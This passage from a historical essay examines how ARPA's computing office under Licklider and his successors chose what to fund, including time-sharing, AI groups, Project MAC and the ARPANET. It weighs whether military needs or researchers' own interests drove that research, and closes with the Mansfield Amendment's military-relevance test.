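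His examples are less clear-cut. He describes the office's first big venture as an effort to spread time-sharing and make it more effective in research. He says the network's official purpose was to solve resource-sharing problems the office had met in running its own programmes. These were bottlenecks in computing research, and they count as bottlenecks in command and control only if one accepts Licklider's argument that the two fields needed the same things. Kita adds that the study ARPA commissioned in 1961 on computers in command never mentioned time-sharing, although it called for better communication between machines and their users.

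### What the funder had to believe

A justification can support only what it persuades somebody to accept, but Ruina did not need much convincing. Licklider thought that Ruina would have been reasonably content with some competent studies of command, but that he saw a chance of something bigger and went along "without being convinced it was feasible". ARPA was spending $50 million to $100 million on returning nuclear warheads through the atmosphere, so $10 million or $15 million for computers was a small risk by comparison.

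Even so, the need for a defensible case affected which research got money. Licklider recalled that most other military research offices were afraid to support AI because they could not have defended it. He himself turned away a mathematical technique that he thought was a good idea, partly because he did not understand it well enough to judge its originality. He also had physicists examine a new approach to general relativity, then declined to fund it. He believed that Lawrence Roberts later paid for the relativity work, with the excuse that it would use some of the office's equipment.

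The command and control justification left Licklider free to choose within interactive computing but made it hard for him to fund much outside it. He had set that limit himself to suit work he already admired, but he then had to keep to it. He could keep the military case general because the sums were small, his superiors were busy and he left after two years. "If I had stayed longer," he said, "I would have had to be specific."

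## The case that funder and researchers enlisted each other

Licklider had been arguing for interactive computing in papers for the Air Force since 1957, five years before he met Ruina, and he had come to the idea partly through air defence work. This complicates both of the accounts so far. Some of the agenda he is said to have brought to ARPA came from the armed forces, but he had also spent years telling the Air Force that it misunderstood its own problem, which is hard to reconcile with the view that Cold War strategy steered him. A third view is that funder and researcher normally draw each other into a project, and that what each of them wants changes along the way.

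### Enrolment

The idea comes from a study of scallops, which were becoming scarce in St Brieuc Bay, in Brittany, in the early 1970s. In *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, the French sociologist Callon (1986) followed three marine researchers who had seen scallop farming in Japan, where the larvae attached themselves to nets hung in the sea and could grow out of reach of starfish. The researchers wanted to find out whether larvae of the French species would also attach themselves to nets.

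Nobody in the bay had asked for the project. The researchers argued that the fishermen needed the answer to have anything to catch in the long run, and that other biologists needed it because they knew almost nothing about the species. Callon calls such a question an "obligatory passage point", because everyone else can reach their own goals only through the researchers' project.

The researchers then had to keep their allies from going elsewhere. They showed the fishermen's representatives graphs of the shrinking stock and described the Japanese results. If this works and the others accept the roles offered to them, they are enrolled. The proposers usually have to make concessions in return. Fellow scientists, for example, accepted the first results on condition that the three researchers credited earlier work.

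Callon thinks that people negotiate over what they want, whereas ordinary bargaining assumes that both sides already know. When the researchers said that the fishermen wanted to restock the bay, they were partly describing the fishermen and partly proposing what fishermen ought to want. If the same is true of a research agency, a historian can't take "what the military wanted" as a fixed point and measure how far the research strayed from it, because somebody had to persuade the military to want it.

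In Callon's story the three researchers do nearly all the enrolling. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) study the Pentagon's published calls for research proposals from 2007 to 2023 and describe enrolment in both directions, which they call "mutual enlistment". The calls recruit academics to military projects, while laboratories' promises affect which projects the Pentagon thinks of. They treat "enlistment" as a synonym for Callon's enrolment and prefer it because it suggests military recruiting.

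They think the arrangement serves both parties, and that the label "basic research" helps academics avoid asking what their work is for. They do not offer enlistment as a compromise between the other two views. Their evidence is recent, so it can't show whether enlistment also describes the 1950s.

### The Truly SAGE System

Licklider first became involved in air defence in 1951, when he joined Project Charles, an MIT study of how to improve it, as what he called "a token psychologist". He then advised MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, where a group of psychologists studied how people pick out information from radar displays. The group had little to do with the laboratory's digital computers, but Wesley Clark, who designed some of them, later showed Licklider a machine that a person could work with directly at a screen, and remembered him as "clearly intrigued".

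In August 1957 Licklider finished a paper called "The Truly SAGE System or Toward a Man-Machine System for Thinking" for a special study by the National Academy of Sciences and the Air Force's research command. The pun in the title implied that SAGE was not yet very wise. Kita describes the typed manuscript, which is among Licklider's papers at MIT.

Licklider imagined a set of centres, each with a large computer and a very big memory, connected by telecommunication lines. Several people would use each computer at once by time-sharing, and the paper was one of the earliest to use the term in that sense. Users could type, write on a display with a stylus, enter curves and graphs, or speak into a microphone. SAGE's consoles already offered all of these except speech. But his users were scientists and engineers, and he wanted to improve "scientific and technical thinking". He sorted the people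 in the system into these thinkers, programmers, maintenance staff and "impedance matchers", who would help the thinkers use the equipment.

This was the "thinking center" of Licklider's 1960 paper, where he also imagined a network of such centres sharing the cost of their memories and programs. Kita concludes that Licklider developed the idea by generalising SAGE, the air defence system. The evidence is good, because the influence goes well beyond the title. SAGE had networked computers, several users and direct work at a console.

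An advocate of the researcher-led view could reply that Licklider was writing for an Air Force study and naturally presented a scientist's library in terms his readers knew. This reply has some merit. John McCarthy, whom historians usually credit with time-sharing, set out his own version in a memo at MIT in 1959. He told Kita he could not remember whether he and Licklider had discussed it before September 1957, so the idea of time-sharing may have had more than one origin.

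SAGE also led to very different machines. IBM used its SAGE work to build Sabre, the reservation system for American Airlines, in which every clerk followed the same fixed procedure to book or cancel a seat. Licklider started from the same network but wanted each user to be able to do something different with it. Both designs grew out of air defence, but that origin did not favour one over the other.

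### Selling symbiosis to the Air Force

In the late 1950s, the Air Force had great hopes for automation. It began work on nearly two dozen computerised command and control systems, most of them descended in some way from SAGE, according to Volmar's *The Computer in the Garbage Can* (2019). In his second paper, Licklider tried to change the Air Force's mind about where these systems should lead.

Licklider gave a talk in November 1958 on behalf of a committee on the roles of men in future Air Force systems. He opened with a parody in which the President presses a golden button and the computer replies, "I am glad that you asked me that question." He told his audience not to expect anything of the kind soon in intelligence work, mission planning or the control of battles. He said machines would need another 10 to 20 years before they could do much military thinking on their own. People would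 remain in the system until then, he argued, so the Air Force should pay for research on how people and machines communicate. He named the partnership "man-computer symbiosis", apparently the first time he used the phrase in a paper. He called SAGE a poor example of it because it was "too much a matter of men aiding the machine".

The Air Force wanted fast decisions and thought that automation would supply them. Licklider accepted the goal but redefined the obstacle, so that fast decisions now depended on his own subject, the psychology of people working with machines. This closely matches Callon's first step.

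In his 1960 paper, Licklider cited an Air Force forecast for AI. According to Kita, he had presented that forecast to the Air Force himself in 1958, so he was repeating to his sponsor an expectation he had helped to form.

In April 1961 Licklider drafted "The Cerebral Frontier", a report to a panel of the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board, for a committee that covered artificial intelligence, bionics (engineering that imitates living things) and man-computer symbiosis. All three were candidates for the same money. Licklider presented symbiosis as the most practical, but admitted that the subjects overlapped. He recommended funding AI as well because capable young researchers were "eager to explore and assimilate the cerebral frontier". Kita takes him to mean Marvin Minsky, McCarthy and others who had helped him with his research on libraries.

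The recommendation was a concession by Licklider, who had warned the Air Force against relying on the promise of thinking machines, but it also gained him allies. Eighteen months later he was at ARPA, and he was soon funding Minsky's and McCarthy's groups.

### How mutual was it?

The evidence that the Air Force influenced Licklider is strong. Its projects introduced him to radar networks and interactive computers, its committees gave him reasons to write, and its research command was the main funder of the 1960 paper. There is less evidence that he influenced the Air Force before 1962. The Air Force paid him and listened to him, and he sat on its Scientific Advisory Board, but none of the three papers shows that it altered a planned system because of what he said.

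ARPA may have been easier to persuade because it already half agreed with Licklider when he arrived. The study that it commissioned in 1961 on computers in command concluded, like Licklider, that people would have to remain the main processors of information. It still made automated command the ultimate goal, and nothing shows that its conclusion about people came from him.

Licklider persuaded the Pentagon to fund interactive computing, but he did not convert even his own office to his belief in people and machines working together. Ivan Sutherland, the successor he chose, told a conference in 1965 that interest in this partnership would eventually give way to computers that dealt with the world directly. He said a laboratory built to help mathematicians prove theorems would be "useless" once a computer could prove new ones by itself.

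Edwards also describes influence in both directions. In his statement for the Computer History Museum, he says that building SAGE helped to reorganise a very traditional military around centralised command. But he thinks a shared picture of the world held the two sides together, whereas in the enlistment view the partnership is a series of deals that either party may leave.

### A view that could explain anything

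The conclusion that both sides shaped the research is suspiciously safe, because whichever side gets its way can be said to have enlisted the other. Rosenzweig's complaint about Edwards applies with more force here, because the enlistment view offers two causes to choose from.

Callon's study offers a partial answer, since the enrolment it describes fails. After the first experiment, about a hundred larvae in the nets were enough to convince the scientists, but in the following years the nets stayed empty. The fishermen's representatives had agreed to the plan, but one Christmas Eve the fishermen dredged up the young scallops that the researchers had been protecting. So a claim of enrolment can be wrong, and one can check it by seeing whether the supposed allies still behave like allies when they have to give something up.

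But Callon also has a word for failure, "dissidence", and can describe a broken alliance as easily as a working one. He calls his own account "no more, but no less valid, than any other". His approach describes events but doesn't by itself predict what we should find at IPTO.

Comparing the three views shows where their predictions differ. Suppose computer scientists have ten topics they want to study, the armed forces have ten they want studied, and four topics are on both lists. All three views allow for money going to those four, so funding them doesn't show which view is right. If money also goes to the six topics only the armed forces wanted, the sponsor is steering, whereas if it goes to the six only the scientists wanted, the researchers are in charge. The enlistment view predicts that most of the money goes to the shared four, and that the lists overlap more ten years later because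 each side has revised its own. The table gives the views' predictions on the other points where they differ.

| | Command and control steered the research | Researchers set the agenda | Each enlisted the other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Topics chosen** | Topics follow military requests, including some that few researchers had proposed | Topics match what researchers were proposing before the money came | Topics that both sides can use grow fastest, and the two sides' later plans converge |
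| **Topics refused** | Managers turn down good research that has no military use | Managers turn down what they and their circle think is poor research | Managers turn down work that either side wants if nobody can connect it to the other's aims |
| **Officials enforce military relevance** | Projects change in substance or end | Researchers rewrite the justification and carry on, or find another funder | Some projects change to suit a military partner, and officials also revise what they ask for |
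| **Research methods** | Researchers adopt the sponsor's tests, even for work it does not fund | Researchers pass the sponsor's tests and otherwise work as before | Researchers help to design the tests and then have to live by them |
| **AI safety funding now** | Agencies pay to prevent failures that matter in military use and neglect the rest | Agencies pay for questions that safety researchers were already asking | Money goes where the two overlap, and shared words such as "trust" change their meaning |

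On this reading, the enlistment view is more than a compromise between the other two, because it requires both the funder and the researchers to have changed, and a historian should be able to date both changes. If researchers' topics in 1970 were the ones they had listed in 1960, and only the Pentagon's requests had changed, then the researchers set the agenda. Licklider's case before 1962 would meet only half of this requirement, because a historian can date the change in his thinking to the 1950s but cannot date a matching change in the Air Force's plans.

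Enforcement of military relevance is the hardest of the five to interpret. If projects changed drastically when officials began to insist on it, that would show that the sponsor could steer research but had done little to steer it before. If little changed, researchers may have relabelled their work, or the work may have been useful to the armed forces all along. Only the content of the projects can distinguish these last two explanations, because researchers could have written the same proposal in either case.

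Each of the three views could also be right about a different period. Researchers might have led for several years, then lost that freedom when Congress took an interest.

Military agencies and AI safety researchers both want systems that work reliably and resist attack, so a grant for reliability research fits every column of the table and doesn't help distinguish between them. Topics that only one side has a strong reason to want studied are more useful. For example, a commander has an obvious interest in whether paint on a truck can fool a target-recognition program, but much less in whether a chatbot gives a lonely teenager bad advice.

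## What IPTO paid for in the 1960s, compared with what the military had asked for

In 1961 ARPA asked the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that did studies for the Pentagon, how commanders could use computers better. A study group there finished *Computers in Command and Control* that November, eleven months before Licklider took up his post. The report is the closest thing to a written order for the research IPTO later funded, though analysts wrote it, not the commanders who would use the machines.

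### What the study group wanted

ARPA wanted to know which command problems computers could help with, what goals the Pentagon should set for automating command, and where it should speed up research. The group warned that people commonly overrated what computers could do. It still made an automated command system the ultimate goal and considered artificial intelligence as a way to get there, because a machine that solved problems and made decisions could take over work staff officers did.

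The group named four promising areas of research. The table sets them beside IPTO's spending under its first two directors, from 1962 to 1966.

| What the study group named in 1961 | What IPTO funded |
| --- | --- |
| Better ways to formulate and analyse problems and to write programs | Systems that let people write and correct programs at a terminal |
| Better procedures and languages for communication between machines and users | Consoles and displays from the start, and a large graphics programme from 1964 |
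| Basic research on pattern perception, concept formation, problem solving, learning and decision making | AI groups that worked mostly on problem solving and the manipulation of symbols |
| More dependable computers and related hardware | New hardware designs from 1964, though dependability seems to have had little attention of its own |
| Nothing about time-sharing | Time-sharing at almost every site |

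Most of IPTO's work fits the list, but the list is so broad that almost any computing research would. Research on problem solving includes both programs that prove theorems and programs that plan air raids. Time-sharing is better evidence of whether IPTO followed the list, because the study group never mentioned it and IPTO was funding it almost everywhere within a year.

### The first nine organisations

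Licklider addressed his April 1963 memo on the "Intergalactic Computer Network" to nine organisations he was funding. Five were universities: MIT, Stanford, the Carnegie Institute of Technology (now Carnegie Mellon), and the University of California's campuses at Berkeley and Los Angeles. SDC and the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) were non-profits. Thompson Ramo Wooldridge was a defence contractor, and Information International was a new company started by Edward Fredkin, a programmer who had worked for Licklider at Bolt, Beranek and Newman. Six of the nine were in California, and none belonged to the armed forces.

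Eight of them worked on projects connected with time-sharing, and four of those also had money for artificial intelligence. Allen Newell led the AI work at Carnegie and John McCarthy led it at Stanford. SDC studied the theory of computation and heuristic programming, which means writing programs that use rules of thumb. At MIT, Marvin Minsky's group worked on problem solving and on programs that handle symbols.

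Licklider wanted a supply of parts and methods that others could assemble in different ways, so he gave each group a piece of interactive computing and did not expect any one contractor to build a complete system. He kept his own accounts by research topic instead of by contract, which baffled ARPA's accountants. When historians asked him in 1988 what the topics had been, he listed operating systems, graphics, databases, languages, displays and the theory of algorithms, among others. He named no command problems, such as tracking aircraft or assessing an attack.

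IPTO also moved money away from SDC, the only contractor with orders to study command. SDC's share of the programme fell from two-thirds when Licklider arrived to about a seventh by the time he left.

At least one of the nine applied interactive computing to command. *Preliminary Investigation on the Application of On-Line Console/Computer Techniques* (Tack and Young, 1963), written by two employees of the defence contractor Thompson Ramo Wooldridge, describes how an Air Force command and control system called 473L might use consoles connected directly to a computer. It discusses what such a system should do and what kind of programming it would need. The Air Force may have paid for this work itself, since 473L was its own system. Either way, the study supports Licklider's claim that commanders could use what his researchers were building. It dates from July 1963, less than a year after he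 arrived.

### Why time-sharing?

Kita finds Licklider's emphasis on time-sharing strange in an office meant to improve command, because commanders needed pictures and early time-sharing systems handled them badly. Suppose a computer gives each of 20 users a tenth of a second in turn. Each user waits up to two seconds for a response, which is tolerable for someone typing commands. But a moving picture has to be updated many times a second, and the computer spends most of each two seconds serving the other 19 users.

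Wesley Clark, who designed the TX-2 computer at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, made this objection in 1960 to an MIT committee that was planning the university's computing, but he lost the argument. He preferred to give one person the whole machine, with a screen. In 1963 Ivan Sutherland used the TX-2 in this way to produce Sketchpad, a program that let a user draw on the screen with a light pen and then move, turn or enlarge the drawing. *ARPA Does Windows* (Fong, 2001) points out that the Army, Navy and Air Force had been supporting Sutherland's project since before IPTO existed. So the armed services were already funding the kind of interactive computing that suited a command post, while IPTO, the office created to work on command and control, was putting its money into time-sharing.

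Time-sharing made economic sense. The National Research Council's *The Organization of Federal Support* (1999) explains why using Grosch's law, a rule of thumb that a large computer's power rose with the square of its price. Two departments with $1 million each could buy two machines with one unit of power apiece, or pool their money and buy one machine with four units. If they shared it equally, each would get two units, twice as much as it could buy alone.

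But Kita thinks economy alone can't explain Licklider's choice, and concludes that he wanted a network of "thinking centers", where many people would use the same store of information. A computer that serves one person at a time can't provide that. This fits what Licklider had been writing since 1957, and it also explains why he funded AI alongside time-sharing, since AI might make it easier for people to communicate with the machine.

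The study group's silence about time-sharing is weaker evidence than it looks, however. The group may not have considered the idea at all, since it was only a few years old in 1961, though Kita thinks they left it out because time-sharing could not support displays. Licklider had also inherited a huge computer and hundreds of programmers at SDC, so letting many of them use it at once was an obvious step, regardless of his views on libraries.

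IPTO's spending moved closer to the 1961 list after Sutherland replaced Licklider. Sutherland made graphics a main theme, backed new hardware, and paid Lawrence Roberts at Lincoln Laboratory to work on combining displays with time-sharing. He was also more sympathetic than Licklider to complete automation, the study group's ultimate goal. No one seems to have ordered the change. It probably happened because Licklider had chosen a graphics researcher to succeed him.

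### Project MAC

Project MAC began at MIT in 1963, and the Pentagon attached few military conditions to it. About $770,000 of the project's $2.3 million annual budget went to AI, and according to the National Research Council's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (1999), that money came "with few specific objectives". The AI share was roughly a hundred times what the Rockefeller Foundation had given for the 1956 summer study that gave the field its name. By 1970 MIT had received $25 million for the whole project.

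Licklider's conditions were mostly about how MIT should work with other people. He wanted a well-argued proposal, because many officials would read it and it was his first. He asked for a summer study that would bring in researchers from across the computer industry. He also wanted MIT to lend him people, for example to visit SDC or help plan the rest of his programme. He left the choice of research groups largely to MIT. The organisers called the effort a project rather than a laboratory because existing laboratories would do much of the work. Licklider wanted a stock of working examples, from protein models to programs for civil engineers, to show visitors what an interactive computer was for.

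MIT already had a time-sharing system, which first ran in 1961. The National Research Council says that a National Science Foundation grant paid for its design, while Licklider remembered the money coming from the Navy. IPTO paid to expand it, and by 1964 it served 24 terminals around the campus, and later 160, of which 30 could work at once. In 1965 Project MAC began a more ambitious system, Multics, with General Electric and Bell Laboratories. Multics was ready in 1969 and could eventually serve 300 people at once.

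Licklider admitted that he had mostly expanded what others had begun. He had planned to stay one year and stayed two, which he thought too short to start and finish anything important, so he funded work already under way in order to have something to demonstrate soon. "There's nothing I can point to with pride" as his own, he said. Berkeley is a partial exception, because it already had a laboratory and a computer but took up time-sharing only after IPTO began to support it.

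The earlier MIT system did not protect its users' data well enough. Multics controlled who could see or change each file, which matters as much to a military intelligence officer as to a professor who shares a computer with several hundred students. Businesses were also eager for time-sharing, and by 1967 about 20 firms were competing to sell it in a market worth $20 million a year.

Senior officers were slower to see interactive computing. Licklider had a console in his Pentagon office only for his last two or three days there. After Sutherland took over, generals and admirals kept coming to try it. He had to move it to a room that fit only one person, because an admiral with junior officers watching was afraid to touch the keys and show he didn't know what to do.

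### Engelbart's workstation

MIT could do more or less as it liked with its time-sharing money. Douglas Engelbart at SRI had less freedom, because Licklider wanted him to use SDC's Q-32 instead of the workstation he had proposed, which would have had its own computer. Engelbart had a contract by early 1963, but the Q-32 was more than 300 miles away and its time-sharing system didn't run until June.

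Engelbart later said that losing the first year was the kind of thing that happens in pioneering work. But the arrangement kept him from studying how a person works when the computer responds immediately, which was the question that interested him. Licklider remembered being content to let Engelbart, who went on to invent the computer mouse, compare pointing devices such as light pens, although a group at Lincoln Laboratory was already doing so.

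Engelbart's case is hard to explain by military need, because an officer following a battle on a screen would also have wanted a computer that responded at once. It doesn't fit the view that researchers set their own agenda either, since Engelbart's agenda lost. The simplest explanation is that Licklider had decided on time-sharing and expected the people he paid to use it. He had been a researcher himself a few months earlier, but he was now the sponsor Engelbart had to satisfy. The Air Force's basic research office had funded Engelbart's ideas before IPTO did, and by Licklider's account it continued to do so.

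### What officials asked for

Licklider also resisted requests from the people he was supposed to serve. The official who wanted to consult 24 databases from his desk already had an unconnected terminal in his office. He did not want IPTO's money, but Licklider refused because he would have become responsible for a job he thought was far too big for him.

Another official, in the Defense Secretary's office, wanted Licklider to spend the money on something quite different. He asked a younger colleague to write a letter saying that he saw no real value in Licklider's research. The colleague disliked the task and warned Licklider, who said he would rather the letter did not go into the system. The colleague suggested they both forget about it, and Licklider never heard of it again. Licklider called this the worst thing that happened to him as a manager. Only his account is on record, but a programme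 that could avoid a formal complaint so easily was not closely supervised.

Licklider did accept a request from the White House. The Kennedy administration was considering a multinational force in which men from several countries might serve on the same ship, and its planners had to consider how 15 heads of government could agree to go to war. Licklider's programme set up experiments at the Institute for Defense Analyses to compare conferences held face to face, by teletype and over simulated video. This was plainly command and control research, on a topic the sponsor had chosen. The effort seems to have been small compared with time-sharing, and Licklider's Pentagon superiors disliked his doing jobs for the White House.

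Licklider also visited Fort Knox and the command centre inside a mountain in Colorado to learn how the armed forces used computers. A colonel named Cleven, who knew the military's etiquette, joined his office and made sure that the right people heard about the programme. Cleven also had to meet the many salesmen who came once they heard that the office had money. Licklider estimated that one in 30 or 40 had something worth funding.

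### How much money there was

IPTO's budget was small enough to escape notice at the Pentagon but very large for computer science. Command and Control Research began in 1961 with $5.8 million. The figures for Licklider's first year differ. Fong gives $7 million, ARPA's fiscal 1963 total was $9 million, and Russell gives about $12 million for 1963. The differences may come from the government's fiscal year, which then began in July, and from the behavioural science money, which some counts probably leave out. By 1965 the budget was $14 million or $15 million. Fong says it more than quadrupled over the office's first eight years, which would put it above $28 million by about 1970.

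Even the largest of the 1963 figures was under 5 per cent of ARPA's budget. Over the decade IPTO usually took between 5 and 10 per cent, and the congressional committees that approved ARPA's spending gave it little attention. Yet Fong says the office's first budget was larger than those of all other federal computer research programmes combined. Officials therefore had larger programmes to worry about even if they thought Licklider was wasting $10 million, but a computer scientist he turned down had lost the best chance of a large grant in the country.

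### Why ARPA built the ARPANET

The ARPANET began in 1966, when IPTO's third director, Robert Taylor, asked ARPA's director, Charles Herzfeld, for money to connect the office's computers. Taylor got $1 million after 20 minutes. Rosenzweig describes two popular accounts of the network's origins. One begins with Taylor and Bolt, Beranek and Newman, the company that built the equipment. The other begins with researchers at RAND wondering how the authorities could communicate after a nuclear war.

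Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, designed a network that would break messages into blocks and send them by whatever routes an attack had left intact. The Air Force was interested, but the law required a separate Pentagon agency, which knew little about digital technology, to build it. In 1965 the Air Force dropped the proposal because it expected the project to go badly. The armed forces had asked for a network that could survive a war, but they hadn't asked IPTO for it, and it was never built. Herzfeld agreed that the military badly needed such a system, but said that "it was not ARPA's mission to do this" and that ARPA's critics would have attacked it for trying.

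Taylor and Roberts gave a different reason for the ARPANET. IPTO's contractors kept asking for expensive computers, and a network would let them use each other's. Taylor also hoped it would connect the separate communities that had formed around each time-shared machine. Licklider had thought about networking much earlier but had put it off. "It was all we could possibly do to make timesharing systems work," he says in History of Computer Communications' *Networking*. Roberts became interested in November 1964, when he discussed what to do next with Licklider and Sutherland on the train to a conference on information systems.

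The contractors did not want the network. Roberts remembered Minsky and McCarthy fighting the idea because outsiders might use their computers. Roberts insisted that everyone IPTO funded take part, and warned that "we are not going to buy you new computers" until they had used up what the network offered. ARPA had put similar pressure on Roberts. He had refused to leave Lincoln Laboratory to run the network until Herzfeld reminded its director that ARPA supplied 51 per cent of the laboratory's funds.

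Roberts's threat is better evidence that the network was meant for resource sharing than anything he or Taylor said later. If sharing had been only an excuse, IPTO would have had no reason to make computer purchases depend on it. The companies that bid to build the network also understood that sharing was its purpose. Severo Ornstein, an engineer at Bolt, Beranek and Newman, took home papers describing a way for computers at different sites to swap data and files. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Beginning, There Was Arpanet*, he told his boss that the firm could build it, but "I can't see what one would want such a thing for". The first four sites, in 1969, were SRI and university campuses in Los Angeles, Santa Barbara and Utah.

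Stephen Lukasik remembered the network's purpose differently. He came to ARPA in 1966 to work on detecting nuclear tests, later directed the agency, and by his own account signed most of the cheques for the network. Lukasik (2019), in *Unpublished Autobiographical Essay of Steve Lukasik at ARPA*, stresses that no single person was responsible for it. He refers readers to his earlier paper "Why the ARPANET Was Built", which gives the goal as using new computer technology to "meet the needs of military command and control against nuclear threats". He wanted the government to keep control of its nuclear forces after an attack and to make better military decisions generally.

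Lukasik's paper includes some evidence that the network was designed mainly for military commanders. Sutherland had wanted any network to be able to "survive a bombing raid", and Baran brought the same concern when he advised Roberts's group. In 1973 ARPA extended the network to Norway, where a seismic station monitored Soviet nuclear tests, the kind of military use Lukasik had joined the agency to support. But he also writes that the early network had "no purely operational users", people who needed it to do a job and had no interest in the technology. That is hard to reconcile with a design mainly for commanders.

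The two accounts conflict less if Taylor was explaining why he proposed the network and Lukasik why ARPA kept paying for it. Taylor got his million dollars before Lukasik had much say over the funding. By the time Lukasik was approving it, ARPA's budget was shrinking and opponents of the Vietnam War in Congress were asking what its projects had to do with national security. He needed a military reason he could defend, and he appears to have believed the one he gave. IPTO probably didn't get the idea from the need for command and control, but that need may well have helped the network grow beyond what Taylor's first million could have paid for.

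### What got little or no money

Licklider refused to fund his old employer, Bolt, Beranek and Newman, because of the conflict of interest, even though it had built an early time-sharing system and its co-founder Leo Beranek went to ARPA to complain. It is less clear why some whole lines of research got so little funding.

Neural networks are the best-known case where IPTO's funding differed from what had been requested. They learn from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units, and most AI today is based on them. The 1961 study group had asked for research on learning and pattern perception, so IPTO might have been expected to fund neural networks, but its early AI money went to people who wrote programs that reasoned with symbols. The Navy funded Frank Rosenblatt, the psychologist who designed the perceptron, the most famous learning machine of the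 period.

Licklider and Minsky both knew the research on neural networks, so ignorance does not explain this. Donald Hebb thanked Licklider for his detailed criticism of the manuscript in the preface to *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), a founding text on how connections between nerve cells might learn. A talk Licklider gave on Hebb's theory inspired a group at IBM to simulate a network of nerve cells on a computer. Licklider was also paying for research on real nerve cells from his behavioural science budget. Minsky had written his doctoral thesis on neural networks before he turned to symbolic AI.

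None of this shows that IPTO turned neural-network researchers away. The two refusals that Licklider described in detail concerned a mathematical technique for engineers and a version of general relativity. The National Research Council lists pattern recognition among the AI topics that IPTO supported. People built perceptrons to recognise patterns, though other methods could do it too. A historian would need to see the proposals to know whether people like Rosenblatt applied and were refused, or never applied because they already had funding from elsewhere.

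IPTO could have hurt researchers such as Rosenblatt without rejecting their proposals. Licklider recalled that other officials used his budget as an argument against giving the Navy's research office more money for computing, saying that ARPA had so much that it should do the work. The Navy's office funded Rosenblatt, so researchers in his position could have lost money because of a programme that had never considered their work. There is no evidence that this happened to him. Licklider also thought that the other offices gained something, because they helped ARPA spend its money.

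Small computers for one person also got little early support. Clark was designing one, the LINC, while IPTO was funding time-sharing. Licklider knew the argument for single-user machines well. He and Clark wrote in a 1962 paper that computing was getting cheaper and that it was "no longer wholly uneconomic" for one person to think with a medium-sized machine, but a few months later he began to fund time-sharing instead.

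IPTO assumed that individual researchers could find support elsewhere, but the National Science Foundation's figures make this doubtful. In 1967 the foundation's computing office had a budget of $12.8 million, of which $11.3 million went to institutional support, mainly for university computing services. The remaining $1.5 million covered everything else, including research and teaching in all of computer science. Project MAC alone received more than that in an average year. IBM might also have supported AI researchers, but an internal report in about 1960 had argued strongly against broad support for the field.

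The four places that mattered most for AI were MIT, Carnegie, Stanford and, from 1966, SRI. IPTO's concentrated funding gave them good computers and a steady income, but it also let a few professors decide which approaches most of the next generation would learn. Only the groups at MIT and Carnegie were older than IPTO. McCarthy started Stanford's after he moved there from MIT in 1963, and SRI's came later still. IPTO therefore did not invent the approaches that MIT and Carnegie taught, but its money let those two groups, which had started small, grow much larger.

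The same policy later helped to spread the research, perhaps by accident. The National Research Council says that ARPA trained many young researchers but did little to help them continue that work at other universities. Many took their skills to companies. When Taylor joined the new Palo Alto research centre of Xerox, a photocopier company, he recruited largely from groups that IPTO had funded. In 1971 he proposed building a computer for one person to use alone. Xerox paid for the result, the Alto of 1973, which had its own processor, a full-page screen and a mouse. It was close to what Engelbart had asked IPTO for ten years earlier.

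## What happened when the Pentagon demanded closer military relevance, 1969 to 1993

From 1969, Congress and the Pentagon pressed ARPA to show what its research did for the armed forces. IPTO kept funding many of the same laboratories, so the change comes close to a natural experiment, in which one condition changes and most others stay the same. The experiment is imperfect because the agency's budget also shrank in the early 1970s and grew in the 1980s, and some projects would have run into technical trouble under any sponsor.

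### The Mansfield Amendment

Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the US Senate, thought universities depended too much on military money. *Congress Requires Relevance for DOD Research*, a February 1970 news report in Physics Today, quotes his comparison of two budget requests. The Defense Department wanted $311 million for the kind of research universities do, and the National Science Foundation wanted $277 million. Mansfield hoped to bring the Pentagon's figure down to a quarter of the foundation's by the middle of 1971. He said it "would not be a national calamity" if universities ended up with less money overall.

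The Mansfield Amendment became section 203 of the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 91-121* (1969), which authorised defence spending for the 1970 fiscal year. The section barred the Defense Department from using the act's money for any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

The word "direct" was hard to apply. Donald MacArthur, a senior Pentagon research official, told Physics Today that he could rarely link a project to a military function in one step, "but I could show it in three steps". A study of how people remember words, for instance, might lead to better computer languages, which might lead to better programs for a command post.

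The Pentagon at first told Congress that it already funded only relevant research and did not expect to need a new kind of review. This angered Mansfield. In December 1969 the Deputy Secretary of Defense, David Packard, ordered project managers to write a plain statement of what each project was for and which military function it served. They had to end any project that served none.

Congress relaxed the rule within a year. In October 1970, *Public Law 91-441* (1970) required only "a potential relationship" to a military function, and left the Secretary of Defense to judge whether one existed. The new test was much easier to pass, but it applied to more money. Section 203 had covered one year's funds, whereas its replacement covered defence research funds under "this or any other Act". Congress also said it wanted more basic research, with a larger share of the support coming through the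 National Science Foundation.

Accounts differ on the date of the Mansfield Amendment partly because it became law in November 1969 as part of the act for the 1970 fiscal year, which had begun that July. The Pentagon then carried out its review early in 1970. The law allowed basic research if somebody could show a clear military use for it, and Congress replaced that test with a weaker one. Roland, who dates the amendment to 1970, therefore goes too far in describing it as a ban on basic research that Congress repealed the next year.

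### How ARPA passed the test

At Mansfield's request the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, checked how the Pentagon had applied the rule. GAO's *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* found that the Army, Navy and Air Force had disqualified 434 of about 6,600 basic research projects. About half of these had money from that fiscal year, worth $8.8 million, or some 2 per cent of the research budget. At the same time, the Pentagon was separately cutting basic and applied research by 13 to 15 per cent. In that first year, then, the shortage of money was a much bigger threat to researchers than the new test, although without the test many of the disqualified projects would probably have been funded for years more.

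The department had given its reviewers no common standard, and they disagreed widely. In the Navy's general physics programme, the first two levels of review rejected five of 200 projects, and the final review rejected 47. An Air Force committee rejected 88 astronomy projects, but a senior official restored 73. The Navy dropped a study of diet and tooth decay that it had funded for 14 years, partly because most sailors did not serve long enough to benefit.

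ARPA reviewed its 403 projects and found every one relevant. It asked for at least one military application per project, which its staff could describe in very general terms. In one project, due to cost nearly $9.6 million, two universities were developing computer tools for social scientists. ARPA suggested that the tools could help officers find a suitable harbour, explain why a few pilots in the Korean War had shot down many aircraft while others shot down none, or help design a command and control system. GAO thought the National Science Foundation would have been a more suitable sponsor. Officials in the armed services told GAO that almost any project could look relevant with "the proper phrases".

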